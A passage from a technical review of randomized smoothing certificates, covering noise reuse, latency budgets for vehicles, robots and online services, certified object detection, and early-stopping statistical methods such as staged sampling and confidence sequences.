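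They warn that a dishonest company could fake certificates for a known test set. For the ordinary trained networks they tested, the two procedures gave almost identical results. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, for example, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 60.0% with the special sampler and 60.2% with the standard one.

The most efficient way to use the special sampler is to apply each batch of noise to every test image before drawing the next. This requires having all the images in advance, so a live system that receives inputs one at a time has to store the noise instead. For ImageNet-sized inputs, 1,000 noise patterns take up 0.6 gigabytes and fit easily in a GPU's memory, while 100,000 take up 60 gigabytes.

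Faster processors also need noise at a higher rate. An H200 running ResNet-50 at full speed would use about 14 billion random values a second, 80 times as many as the V100 in these tests. The V100 timings don't show that ordinary noise would still add almost no time at that rate, and the hardware benchmarks don't include noise.

### Reusing noise

A system that stores its noise applies the same patterns to every input. Voráček and Hein note that each certificate remains valid, but that failures on different images are no longer independent. The average number of invalid certificates stays the same, but they cluster differently. Suppose a camera records 1,000 frames and each certificate has exactly a one-in-a-thousand chance of being invalid. With fresh noise for every frame, the chance of at least one invalid certificate is 63%, and there will rarely be more than a few. With the same noise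 throughout and an unchanging scene, the chance falls to 0.1%, but if one certificate is invalid, all 1,000 are.

This reasoning holds only if nobody chose the input using knowledge of the noise. For an input fixed before the noise is drawn, the failure probability α limits invalid certificates to at most one draw in a thousand. In Cohen and colleagues' procedures, each call draws its noise after the input arrives, so an attacker cannot fit the input to the noise. If the noise is stored and an attacker knows it, the attacker can search for inputs on which that sample is misleading, and α no longer limits the chance of success.

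If f is evenly split between two classes on an input, no radius is justified. With n = 100, CERTIFY wrongly issues a certificate for such an input if at least 66 votes in its second sample go to the guessed class, which has a probability of about 0.0009 when the noise is random. An attacker with the stored noise could test such inputs privately and would need about 1,100 attempts on average if the votes on different inputs were independent. One H200 could run these attempts in little more than a second. Similar inputs receive similar votes, so a blind search would take longer, but an attacker who also has the network can calculate which changes to the input would shift the votes on all 100 known copies at once. Voráček and Hein raise the same statistical problem about another group's reported attack on randomized smoothing. That attack refined its perturbation over many trials, and with enough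 candidates, one will eventually succeed by luck.

An attacker's knowledge of the noise does not affect certificates that the system calculated for inputs chosen without that knowledge. These certificates describe the smoothed classifier g, which depends on the distribution of the noise and not on any particular sample. But the live system only estimates g, and an attacker who knows the noise can look for an altered input within the certified radius on which the estimate is wrong. This is probably easier when the sample is smaller, because the attacker has fewer votes to shift.

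Keeping the noise secret only partly helps. With fixed noise, the system always gives the same answer to the same input, so an attacker who uses trial and error to find an input the system gets wrong can reuse it. That input may not work again if the system draws fresh noise each time. A fixed seed has the same weakness as stored noise, even though the software appears to generate new values each time, and developers often fix seeds to make results repeatable.

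On the V100 timings, reusing ordinary Gaussian noise saves a live system almost no time, so the system should draw new noise after each input arrives, from a seed that an attacker cannot predict. The special sampler, at its measured speed, would take about 12 seconds to generate new noise for 1,000 passes on one ImageNet-sized image, so a live system using it would have to either prepare the noise in advance and discard it after one use or accept the risks of reuse.

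## Deadlines in vehicles, robots and online services

A live system can spend only part of its latency budget on noisy passes. It also needs time to capture the input, transfer it and act on the answer. If D is the budget, r the time the other stages take, v the processor's throughput and k the number of images it has to handle in the same period, then each image can have about

n = v(D − r)/k

noisy passes.

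A system that receives a continuous stream of inputs must also keep up with the rate at which they arrive. A camera recording ten frames a second delivers a new frame every 100 milliseconds. If the vote on each frame takes longer than that, the processor falls further behind with every frame or has to skip some. A developer can keep up by adding processors and giving each one a different frame, but this doesn't shorten the time each vote takes.

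The latency budget depends on the system. A car at 108 km/h covers 3 metres in 100 milliseconds, and vehicle cameras commonly record 10 to 30 frames a second. Robots controlled by large networks often plan a short series of movements and need a new plan only when the series runs out. For interactive services, designers commonly treat a tenth of a second as the longest delay that feels immediate and one second as the longest that doesn't interrupt a user's train of thought. The table uses example budgets in these ranges, not requirements from a safety standard, and assumes that half of each budget is left for noisy passes.

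| Setting | Budget | Left for noisy passes | Processor | ResNet-50 passes per image | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One camera, 30 frames a second | 33 ms | 17 ms | Jetson AGX Orin | 107 | 1.53σ |
| One camera, 10 frames a second | 100 ms | 50 ms | Jetson AGX Orin | 321 | 2.03σ |
| Six cameras, 10 frames a second | 100 ms | 50 ms | Jetson AGX Orin | 53 | 1.16σ |
| Robot, new plan every half second | 500 ms | 250 ms | Jetson AGX Orin | 1,606 | 2.63σ |
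| Online request, immediate | 100 ms | 50 ms | One H200 | 4,731 | 2.98σ |
| Online request, one second | 1,000 ms | 500 ms | One H200 | 47,310 | 3.62σ |

The maximum certified radius is again calculated from a unanimous vote at α = 0.001. None of these time budgets allows the usual 100,000 forward passes, but several allow a few hundred.

These counts are optimistic, because they use benchmark throughput and because ResNet-50 is much smaller than most networks that locate objects or control robots.

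### Why a driving scene is harder than a photograph

ResNet-50 assigns one class to a whole image, but a vehicle has to detect and locate every car, pedestrian and sign in view. One way to use ordinary smoothing is to have a detector cut out each object and then run a smoothed classifier on each cut-out. If a frame contains 20 objects, the 321 passes that fit into 50 milliseconds leave 16 for each, with a ceiling of 0.38σ on the certified radius. The failure probability α also applies to each object separately. To keep the chance of any invalid certificate in the frame below 0.001, the developer has to divide α by 20, which lowers the ceiling to 0.10σ.

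This approach also leaves the detector unprotected. If an attacker makes the detector miss a pedestrian, the classifier never receives the cut-out, so the attacker does not need to fool the classifier.

In a moving car, a certificate can also be out of date by the time it is finished. One H200 needs 1.06 seconds for 100,000 ResNet-50 passes. In that time, a camera recording ten frames a second delivers ten more frames, and a car at 108 km/h travels 32 metres.

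The old certificate covers a new frame only if that frame is within the certified radius of the old frame. Changing all 150,528 values of an ImageNet-sized image by one brightness level out of 255 moves the image a distance of 1.52, while the traffic light certified earlier with 100,000 passes had a radius of 0.57. A slight change in lighting or ordinary sensor noise can therefore put the next frame outside the radius even if nothing in the scene has moved, so each frame needs its own vote.

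### Certifying boxes instead of labels

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with four coordinates, a class label and a score. The coordinates are continuous, so noisy passes rarely agree exactly and a majority vote doesn't work. Averaging also works poorly, because a few extreme outputs can shift the average a long way. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) used the median instead in *Detection as Regression* and produced the first certified defence for object detectors.

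Median smoothing runs the detector on n noisy copies of the image, sorts the n values of each coordinate and returns the middle one. Its guarantee comes from the same argument about shifted Gaussian distributions that gives the certified radius. If an attacker changes the image by at most ε, the new median must lie between two percentiles of the old values, Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ). Chiang and colleagues used σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36, which gives the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. If the central 85% of noisy copies place the left edge of a car within a range of five pixels, no permitted change can move the smoothed edge out of that range.

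The procedure has to estimate the true percentiles from the sample and widen the range to allow for error. Chiang and colleagues used 2,000 noisy copies and required 99.999% confidence in each bound, which amounts to using roughly the 5th and 95th percentiles of the sample. Getting any bound at this confidence takes at least 148 copies. With only 148, the bounds are the most extreme values in the sample, so one badly placed box can ruin the certificate.

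Matching the boxes is harder than taking the median, because the length and order of a detector's list change with the noise. If the third box is a dog in one noisy copy and a car in the next, its median position is meaningless. Chiang and colleagues therefore grouped boxes by label and image region and sorted each group by location, so that a dog detected in only some copies does not affect how the boxes for cars are matched. They also placed a denoiser, a network that removes most of the added noise, in front of the detector, because they had not trained the detector on noisy images.

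The test used 5,000 photographs of everyday scenes from the MS-COCO collection. Average precision measures how well a detector finds objects while avoiding false detections. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. For certified average precision, even the worst box within the bounds has to meet this overlap requirement, and the label has to stay the same.

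| Detector | Ordinary average precision | Smoothed | Certified at ε = 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 48.66% | 31.93% | 4.21% |
| Mask R-CNN | 51.28% | 30.53% | 1.67% |
| Faster R-CNN | 50.47% | 29.89% | 1.54% |

Most of YOLOv3's remaining performance depended on box grouping and the denoiser. With boxes sorted by score but not grouped, its smoothed precision was 17.60% and its certified precision was 1.24%. With the best grouping but no denoiser, they were 9.49% and 0.44%.

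The certified figures probably understate how well the smoothed detector resists attacks. When Chiang and colleagues attacked it, the share of objects it found fell by only 1.1%. But the attack was fairly weak, with 20 steps and five noise samples per step. The drop from 48.66% to 31.93% is a more serious obstacle for a vehicle, because it affects every frame, even without an attack.

All these tests ran offline on stored photographs. Chiang and colleagues estimated that the method takes 2,000 times as much computation as ordinary detection. To finish 2,000 passes in 50 milliseconds, a processor would need to run 40,000 detections a second for each camera. The Jetson AGX Orin runs 6,424 passes a second with ResNet-50, a much lighter network. Chiang and colleagues also judged the certified precision far too low for real applications, so faster hardware alone would not make the method usable.

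### Cameras combined with lidar

Many automated vehicles combine camera images with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Huang, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *COMMIT*, certified such systems against changes in the scene instead of small changes in pixel values. In one test, the car ahead could turn by up to 30 degrees in either direction, and in the other, it could be anywhere from 10 to 15 metres away. Either change alters many pixels and laser points by far more than a single smoothing certificate can cover.

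COMMIT therefore joins many small certificates together. For rotation, the procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the 60-degree range into 600 intervals of 0.1 degrees and obtain the camera image and lidar points for each.
2. Add noise to both inputs and run the detector 1,000 times per interval.
3. Use median smoothing to bound the detector's output for all inputs within a small distance of each one.
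4. If these distances are large enough to cover the gaps between neighbouring angles, take the worst bound as the guarantee for the whole range.

The distance in step 3 allows for different noise in the two sensors. If the largest gap is M_x in the image and M_p in the lidar points, the percentiles depend on √(M_x²/σ_x² + M_p²/σ_p²), which replaces ε/σ in the single-image formula. The guarantee also assumes that, within each tiny interval, the scene changes no more than it does at the interval's ends. Huang and colleagues checked this assumption by experiment but did not prove it.

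They tested five detectors on 62 scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator, at 95% confidence. One certificate guaranteed that the system would report the car ahead with a confidence score of at least 0.8. The other guaranteed that the predicted box would overlap the true one by at least half by volume. The certified shares for rotations of up to 30 degrees were as follows.

| Detector | Sensors | Detection certified | Box certified |
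|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.81% | 0% |
| SECOND | Lidar | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50.00% | 53.23% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 0% |
| MVX-Net | Both | 99.71% | 0% |

Huang and colleagues' summary reports certified detection in all scenes, which FocalsConv achieved, and certified boxes in 53.23%, which CLOCs achieved. No detector did well on both. The 99.71% reported for MVX-Net must be a mistake. With 62 scenes, the closest possible values are 98.39% and 100%. The same table also puts the smoothed detector's success under attack at 93.55%, and a valid guarantee cannot exceed that figure.

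A rotation certificate takes 600,000 detector runs per scene, or ten minutes at 1,000 runs a second. That is too slow for a moving vehicle, and the procedure also needs images of the same scene with the car ahead at each of 600 angles. A simulator can produce these images, but a vehicle on the road has only the view in front of it. The box certificate also needs the true position of the car ahead, which isn't available on the road. Huang and colleagues therefore place certification before deployment, and only smoothed prediction runs on the road.

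### Robot commands and movements

Vision-language-action models are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot motion. Many return a chunk, a short series of movements. The robot carries out the first part and then runs the network again. A robot that makes 50 movements a second and uses 25 from each chunk needs a new chunk every half second. Using more of each chunk allows more time for noisy passes, but the robot then acts for longer on an old view of the scene.

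Ordinary smoothing applies directly if a robot chooses from a fixed list of commands. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* describes this for Stretch 3, a mobile robot with a gripper, whose commands include moving forward, stopping and opening the gripper. Each command is a class, and a second program can correct misspelt commands before they are counted. The researchers didn't test this use on a robot or in simulation.

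The timings come from the experiment with LLaVA and harmful requests, which ran on four A100 data-center GPUs. Generating up to about 50 noisy answers took 1.6 seconds, roughly as long as one ordinary answer. Generating 100 took 2.8 seconds, and 1,000 took 38 seconds. These figures are only a rough guide for robots, because a short command should take less time to generate than a written answer. With a delay of 2.8 seconds, a robot moving at half a metre a second would travel 1.4 metres before a vote of 100 was complete.

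Each such certificate covers one command, not the whole task. If a task takes 200 commands and each certificate has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being invalid, about 18% of tasks will include at least one invalid certificate.

Most vision-language-action models return continuous movements, so counting votes for identical outputs is useless. Median smoothing could bound each coordinate separately, but the medians may not form a sensible movement when combined. For example, if half of the noisy passes steer the arm to the left of a cup and half to the right, the combined medians could mix parts of both paths.

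*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) certifies continuous robot movements against a printed patch or altered surface texture that occupies a limited area of the image. Like randomized smoothing, the method needs many network runs per decision, but it uses masks instead of Gaussian noise. It covers one part of the image with a mask and calculates a movement. It then adds a second mask at each allowed position in turn and recalculates. If all the results stay close to the first movement, the robot carries out that movement. At least one of the second masks must have hidden the whole patch, so the chosen movement is close to one that the patch could not have influenced.

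With an 8-by-8 grid of mask positions, one of the settings Lu and colleagues tested, a certified decision takes at least 66 runs: one on the full image, one with the first mask and 64 with a second mask added. The method drops a first mask as soon as one result disagrees too much and tries the next, so a decision can take up to 4,161 runs. Lu and colleagues report success rates but no run times.

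Unlike the detection and lidar studies, CertVLA includes physical trials. Lu and colleagues had a robot arm running a model called π0.5 pick up and place objects, with ten trials per condition. The arm succeeded in nine trials without a patch attack and four with one. With the defence, it succeeded in six trials under attack, and in three of these every decision had a certificate. With so few trials, the improvement from four to six could be due to chance. In simulation, the defended model completed an average of 90.75% of tasks under patch attack, and 76.5% with a certificate for every decision.

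These trials don't show that the method can keep up with a moving scene such as traffic, because objects on a table stay still while the robot calculates. Even a full set of certificates guarantees only that the robot's movements stayed close to what they would have been without the patch. That ensures success only if movements that close are always enough to complete the task.

A robot can avoid running its network repeatedly for each action if the certificate covers average performance over a whole task. In policy smoothing, the controller adds noise to each observation once, runs the network once and acts on the result, so it adds almost no delay. The certificate comes from episodes simulated beforehand and gives a lower bound on the average reward the controller earns while an attacker alters its observations. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) presents a training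 method that raises this bound and uses 10,000 simulated episodes for each certificate.

This certificate is much weaker for any single decision because it limits the attacker's total change over the episode, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes at each step. In one test task, balancing a pole on a cart for up to 200 steps, a total budget of 1.0 spread evenly over all 200 steps allows a change of only 0.07 at each. The guarantee also concerns an average over many episodes, so it does not show whether a robot's next movement is safe. Wang and colleagues tested the cart, three Atari games and simulated highway driving, in which the network received data on the motion of nearby cars instead of camera images. On the cart task, their training method at best doubled the certified reward.

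### Load and queues in online services

An online service that makes n noisy passes per request needs about n times as much computation to serve the same number of users. At its full ResNet-50 throughput, an H200 could answer about 94,600 single-pass requests a second. It could answer about 946 requests a second with 100 passes each, 95 with 1,000 passes, and less than one with 100,000.

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* notes in passing that the savings from batching may disappear in production. Many services already fill their batches with requests from different users. Noisy copies then take up space that other users' requests could fill, instead of using idle parts of the processor.

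Noisy passes also lengthen the queue. Suppose requests arrive at random times and a processor handles them one after another, taking S seconds for each. If the processor is busy for a share ρ of the time, the average wait before it starts on a request is

W = ρS/(2(1 − ρ)).

The share of time the system is busy, ρ, is the number of requests per second multiplied by S. Raising n increases both S and ρ, so the wait grows faster than n. For 1,000 passes per request on one H200, S is 10.6 milliseconds and the formula gives these times.

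| Requests per second | Processor busy | Average wait | Average total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 50% | 5 ms | 16 ms |
| 76 | 80% | 21 ms | 32 ms |
| 85 | 90% | 48 ms | 58 ms |
| 90 | 95% | 100 ms | 111 ms |
| 94 | 99% | 523 ms | 534 ms |

At 85 requests a second, increasing n by 10%, from 1,000 to 1,100 passes, raises the average total time from just under 60 milliseconds to about half a second. Above 1,113 passes, the queue never clears. The slowest 1% of requests wait much longer than average, so a service that has to meet a tail-latency target must leave a good part of its processing capacity idle. Smoothing also makes it easier for an attacker to overload a service, because each request uses 1,000 passes.

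A service could choose a smaller n when the queue is long. The certificates remain valid if the service fixes n before it counts any votes for that request, but users then get smaller radii at busy times.

Smoothing causes an additional delay in chatbots, which usually display an answer word by word as the model produces it. A service that votes on complete answers, as in the LLaVA experiment, cannot show the first word until all n answers are finished.

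### Commercial vision services

The cost of repeated requests already limited the first experiments on commercial services. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) describes a way to certify an image classifier that someone else trained and whose inner workings are secret. The user adds noise to an image, passes it through a denoiser and sends the result to the service. The user needs the denoiser because they cannot retrain the service's network on noisy images. The denoiser and the service together act as the base classifier, so the usual guarantee applies.

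Researchers tested randomized smoothing on Microsoft's Azure Computer Vision, Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's Rekognition and Clarifai. They used 100 ImageNet photographs, with 100 noisy copies of each at σ = 0.25, and counted the service's highest-scoring label for each copy as its vote. Adding a denoiser gave higher certified accuracy than sending the noisy images directly. Their budget limited them to 100 copies per photograph, which limited the certified radius to 0.38. Even so, each version of the defence needed 40,000 requests across the four services.

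A customer who smooths a service from outside pays for every noisy copy and has to wait for the slowest reply. The provider may also replace its network halfway through a vote, in which case the count mixes two base classifiers and the certificate is valid for neither. A provider could avoid these problems by running the noisy copies itself, and *Denoised Smoothing* suggests that providers could offer robust versions of their networks without retraining them.

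### Matching known pictures

Online platforms use perceptual hashes to recognize pictures they have seen before, such as harmful images they have removed. A perceptual hash is a short code that is similar for similar pictures. An attacker can alter a picture slightly so that its code no longer matches. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes DualShield, a defence that applies smoothing to the decision whether two pictures match. DualShield adds noise to both the stored reference picture and the new upload, compares their codes and repeats this many times. It also makes small changes to each reference picture before publication so that later copies are easier to recognize.

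Each certified match takes 5,100 noisy comparisons, 100 to choose the answer and 5,000 to calculate the bound. Each comparison involves two pictures, so the hash network runs 10,200 times. A platform could reduce the number of runs by storing the codes of noisy reference pictures and reusing the noisy copies of an upload for every reference. Checking one upload against a million references would still take 5.1 billion code comparisons.

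An ordinary hash search could first narrow the million references down to a few candidates, but this would undermine the guarantee. If an upload were altered to evade the ordinary hash, its matching reference would not be among the candidates, and the smoothed comparison of the two would never run. The certificate applies only to a particular pair of pictures, so the platform still needs a reliable way to find that pair.

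The number of samples almost entirely determines DualShield's certified radii. With σ = 0.10 and α = 0.001, 5,000 unanimous votes can certify a radius of at most 0.2993. Seven of the eight hash systems that Sun, Kim and colleagues tested have exactly this average radius, and the eighth has 0.2987, so the noisy comparisons were unanimous or nearly so for almost all of the 300 picture pairs per system. More samples would have produced larger radii, while 1,000 would have limited them to 0.25.

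A radius of 0.3 is tiny for the pictures in these tests, which have 786,432 values each. An attacker could reach it by changing about 5,800 of those values, less than 1%, by one brightness level. Rounding a picture's values to whole brightness levels typically moves it by about 1.0. The attacks in the experiments changed pictures by 40, 90 and 180, so the certificates cover none of them.

DualShield's measured resistance to attack is more relevant to a platform. It reduced the average success rate of attackers with full knowledge of the hash from 98.6% to 11.8%. The attacks computed each altered picture before smoothing was applied, so an attack designed around the noisy vote might do better. Smoothing alone reduced the rate only to 43.8%, and the rest of the improvement came from changing the reference pictures before publication. A platform cannot do that for harmful pictures that already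 circulate elsewhere, because attackers have the unchanged originals.

The defence also made some systems worse at their ordinary task. For one hash, SSCD, the share of pictures that escaped recognition after simple edits, mainly cropping and rotation, rose from 0.5% to 23.6%. Another hash, C-PDQ, matched every unrelated pair in the tests, with or without DualShield. It has the maximum certified radius, but this guarantees only that its answer will stay the same, even though that answer is useless.

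Sun, Kim and colleagues ran these experiments offline and left the computational demands to future work. Of these studies, only *Denoised Smoothing* used commercial services, and the researchers calculated the certificates outside those services. None of the studies reports smoothing certificates in a production vehicle, robot or online service, although a company could be using them without having published anything.

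## Stopping the sampling early

CERTIFY makes the same number of noisy passes for every input, even when the first few dozen votes are enough for the system's purpose. Early stopping ends the sampling at that point. It keeps the vote and the pointwise certificate, unlike a surrogate, which replaces the vote with a single prediction.

### Measuring a radius and checking a radius

CERTIFY computes the largest radius it can prove, so it needs a precise estimate of the top-class probability p_A. Many systems only need to check whether a fixed radius r holds, and for that p_A just has to exceed the threshold Φ(r/σ). With σ = 1 and r = 0.5, the threshold is 0.691. If f returns the guessed class on about 99% of noisy copies, the radius holds whether the exact figure is 98% or 99.5%.

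Voráček found that, for a CIFAR-10 network with σ = 1, narrowing p_A down to an interval 0.01 wide took about 200,000 noisy passes on average. Deciding whether the radius was at least 0.5 took 531.

For most such decisions, the usual 100,000 passes are far more than necessary. In Voráček's example, the true probability is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.4. After 1,000 passes, the chance of wrongly placing the probability below the threshold is about two in a billion.

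### Why an ordinary interval allows only one look

The guarantee no longer holds if the Clopper–Pearson bound is recalculated after every vote and sampling stops as soon as the bound passes the threshold. The failure probability α covers one calculation at a sample size fixed in advance, and each further calculation raises the probability of a misleading result.

Suppose f returns the guessed class on exactly half of all noisy copies, so that no radius is justified. With α = 0.001, ten unanimous votes are enough for a certificate, and they occur by chance with probability 0.00098, which is nearly all of α. A system that keeps sampling and checking will also issue a certificate if 13 of the first 14 votes agree, which raises the total chance of a false certificate to 0.0016. If it continues indefinitely, it is certain to issue a false certificate eventually.

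The same rule prevents a system from drawing more votes and testing again when the first result falls just short, because the bound it calculated from the first 100,000 votes has already used its whole failure probability. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) similarly warns that, in robot testing, a fixed-sample test becomes invalid if the data are tested repeatedly or if the decision to stop depends on them.

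### Sampling in stages

A system can look several times if it divides α among the looks. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, check a fixed radius r in up to four stages of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 noisy passes:

1. Guess the top class from 100 separate passes, as in CERTIFY.
2. Run the next stage on new noisy copies and calculate a lower bound on p_A, using a failure probability of α/4.
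3. If the lower bound reaches the threshold, return the class with radius r.
4. Otherwise, calculate an upper bound. If it is below the threshold, abstain, because more votes would almost certainly not help.
5. If neither bound settles the matter, go on to the next stage. Abstain if the last stage is also inconclusive.

Each stage can issue a false certificate with probability at most α/4, so the total probability is at most α. The last stage has 120,000 passes instead of 100,000 to make up for its smaller share of α.

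The method's best-known result, a 55-fold reduction in noisy passes, was obtained with the averaged outputs of ten networks as the base classifier and a required radius of only 1σ. The table gives the percentage of inputs that finished in each stage. The averages follow from these percentages and include the 100 passes used for the guess.

| Base classifier | Required radius | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Average passes | Reduction |
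|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ten networks | 1σ | 84.8 | 10.2 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 1,800 | 55-fold |
| CIFAR-10, one network | 1σ | 75.4 | 16.0 | 5.6 | 3.0 | 4,900 | 20-fold |
| CIFAR-10, one network | 3σ | 48.8 | 11.6 | 29.4 | 10.2 | 16,900 | 6-fold |
| ImageNet, three networks | 2σ | 21.2 | 75.0 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 2,300 | 43-fold |
| ImageNet, three networks | 3.5σ | 65.4 | 7.4 | 3.2 | 24.0 | 32,100 | 3-fold |

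The savings shrink at large radii because the early stages cannot certify them, even if the votes are unanimous. With a quarter of α, 100 unanimous votes certify a radius of at most 1.41σ. Certifying 3σ takes about 6,100 unanimous votes, so the first two stages can only reject inputs at that radius. Only the last stage can certify 3.5σ.

The 55-fold figure is also relative to standard certification of the same ten-network combination. Each noisy pass can require ten network runs, so the average certificate takes up to 18,000 runs. Standard certification of a single network takes five to six times as many. Horváth and colleagues reduce the runs further by skipping the other five networks in a pass when the first five agree. Used alone, this shortcut made certification 1.6 times faster without lowering the average radius.

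Horváth and colleagues proved that the staged method respects α, but they chose the stage sizes by experiment, so Voráček's description of the method as "only a heuristics" is fair only for those sizes. The method is inefficient because it gives every stage the same share of α and discards the votes from earlier stages. It could reuse those votes because α is divided among the stages, and the total failure probability is at most the sum of the stages' failure probabilities even when they share data.

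### A sample size for each input

A system that needs the largest provable radius can still save passes by accepting a small, controlled loss. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, choose the number of passes for each input as follows:

1. Before any input arrives, calculate a table that lists, for each possible p_A, the smallest n whose expected radius is within a chosen distance, such as 0.05, of the radius from 100,000 passes.
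2. For each input, make 1,000 passes and calculate a rough range for p_A.
3. Look up both ends of the range in the table and take the larger n.
4. Make the remaining passes and calculate the certified radius.

On 500 ImageNet images with σ = 1, the input-specific method reduced the total time from 962 minutes to 250, with an average of about 26,000 passes per image. The average certified radius was 0.958, compared with 0.917 when every image received 26,000 passes. One image lost 0.35 of its radius with the uniform sample, while no image lost more than 0.05 with the input-specific method.

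The inputs that f classifies most reliably take the longest. Near p_A = 1, a small improvement in the bound adds a lot to the radius, so these inputs get the most passes in the table. At σ = 1, an input with unanimous votes still needs about 82,000 passes. Park and colleagues describe input-specific budgets as giving fewer samples to easy inputs and more to ambiguous ones, but this method does the opposite. It is therefore unsuitable for a live system in which most inputs are easy. Even the reduced average time is 30 seconds per image on the RTX 2080 Ti that Chen and colleagues used.

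Their procedure also has a statistical flaw. It includes the first 1,000 votes in the final count, although those votes determined the sample size and the Clopper–Pearson bound assumes a size fixed in advance. The effect is probably small when the first votes are a small part of the total. Using only new votes for the final bound would remove the flaw but require 1,000 extra passes per input.

### Confidence sequences

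A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each vote, that all contain the true p_A with probability at least 1 − α. A system can therefore check the interval after every vote and stop at any point without losing this guarantee. Voráček built two such sequences for randomized smoothing.

The simpler one divides α among an unlimited number of looks. It calculates a new interval only when the number of votes has doubled, so 100,000 votes need only about 17 looks. Successive looks get 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on of α. These fractions add up to 1, so the total failure probability never exceeds α. Between looks, the last interval remains valid. In the experiments, Voráček looked more often, each time the number of votes had grown by 10%, and adjusted the fractions to match.

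The second sequence uses an imaginary betting game to test whether p_A could equal some value p:

1. Start with one unit of money.
2. Before each vote, estimate p_A from the votes so far as q = (H + ½)/(t + 1), where H of the t votes went to the guessed class.
3. Bet the share q of the money on the guessed class and the rest on any other result.
4. If the vote goes to the guessed class, multiply the money by q/p. If not, multiply it by (1 − q)/(1 − p).
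5. Rule out p when the money reaches 1/α, which is 1,000 for α = 0.001.

If p_A equals p, the game is fair, meaning that each bet leaves the player's money unchanged on average. By Ville's inequality, a player who starts a fair game with one unit has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever holding 1,000. This bound covers the whole game, so it holds "regardless of when or how often" someone checks the money (*Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, 2026). If the money does reach 1,000, p_A almost certainly does not equal p.

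To check a radius of 0.5 with σ = 1, the system plays the game at the threshold of 0.691. If every vote goes to the guessed class, the money first falls to 0.72, because half of the first bet was on another result. It reaches 1.20 after four votes and passes 1,000 after 25. The system can then rule out 0.691 and every smaller value, which certifies the radius. A Clopper–Pearson bound would need only 19 unanimous votes, but the system would have to decide on 19 beforehand.

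The full sequence requires a game for every possible p, but this takes little computation because the bets do not depend on p and the values of p that are not ruled out always form a single interval. For a fixed radius, a developer can calculate in advance how many votes the guessed class needs after each number of passes. The live system then only has to compare its vote count with a stored table.

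*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) tested the same principle in a simulation of AI agents completing tasks. The simulation ran 8,000 sequences of 500 tasks, with the success rate exactly at the boundary, and checked for a false certificate after every task. With α = 0.05, the highest false-certificate rate among six betting strategies was 4.71%.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Voráček compared the sequences with the staged method on a CIFAR-10 network at σ = 1. The figures are averages per image.

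| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged sampling | 1,976 passes, 0.13 s | 3,593 passes, 0.23 s | 4,623 passes, 0.30 s |
| Doubling sequence | 635 passes, 0.05 s | 2,557 passes, 0.19 s | 2,670 passes, 0.21 s |
| Betting sequence | 531 passes, 0.05 s | 2,169 passes, 0.17 s | 2,130 passes, 0.17 s |

The staged method used 1.7 to 3.7 times as many passes as the betting sequence, but this advantage depends on the network. When Voráček retrained the same design and repeated the test, the betting sequence needed 2,206 passes at radius 0.5, compared with 4,150 for the staged method, and 3,932 at radius 2, compared with 4,760.

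Voráček measured these times with batches of 100 that held noisy copies of several undecided images, so they are not response times for a single input. Mixing images keeps the processor busy even when each one needs only a few more votes. A vehicle with one new camera frame can fill a batch only with copies of that frame, so it can stop sampling only at the end of a batch. Smaller batches allow earlier stopping, but a larger share of the time goes to the fixed overhead of starting each batch.

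### Average and worst-case time

Average latency can stay within a budget even when some inputs far exceed it. An input that goes through all four stages of the staged method takes 131,200 noisy passes, 31% more than standard CERTIFY. In the ten-network test on CIFAR-10, only 0.8% of inputs reached the last stage, but that stage accounted for more than half of all passes.

The slowest certificates can take much longer than the average, as in the three-network ImageNet test at 2σ. At the full ResNet-50 throughput of one H200, the average certificate would take 74 milliseconds and the 99th-percentile latency would be about 355 milliseconds. The slowest 0.8% of inputs, four of the 500 test images, would take 4.2 seconds, and a driving system judged by its 99.9th-percentile latency would have to plan for that delay.

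Slow inputs also delay the requests behind them. If the H200 handles requests one at a time and is busy half the time, the average wait is 37 milliseconds when every request takes the average processing time of 74 milliseconds. With the actual spread of processing times, the average wait is 26 times as long, or nearly a second. Anyone who plans a service's capacity from the average processing time alone would badly underestimate its response times.

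The slow inputs are those with p_A close to the threshold. A standard estimate, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the number of votes needed to tell p_A from a threshold that is a distance d away:

n ≈ ln(1/α)/(2d²).

With α = 0.001, this is about 345 votes for a gap of 0.1, 34,500 for 0.01 and 3.45 million for 0.001. Voráček's measurements follow the same pattern. Doubling the permitted width of the interval for p_A from 0.01 to 0.02 cut the average number of passes to about a quarter, from about 200,000 to between 47,000 and 49,000.

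Hoeffding's estimate ignores that votes vary less when p_A is near 1, so it overstates the number of votes needed for large radii. At a radius of 3σ, the threshold is 0.99865, so p_A can exceed it by at most 0.00135. The estimate for that gap is 1.9 million votes, but 5,114 unanimous votes are enough. The estimate also assumes a sample size fixed in advance, and a confidence sequence needs somewhat more votes. If p_A lies exactly on the threshold, the sequence will almost certainly never reach a decision.

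### Inputs chosen to prolong sampling

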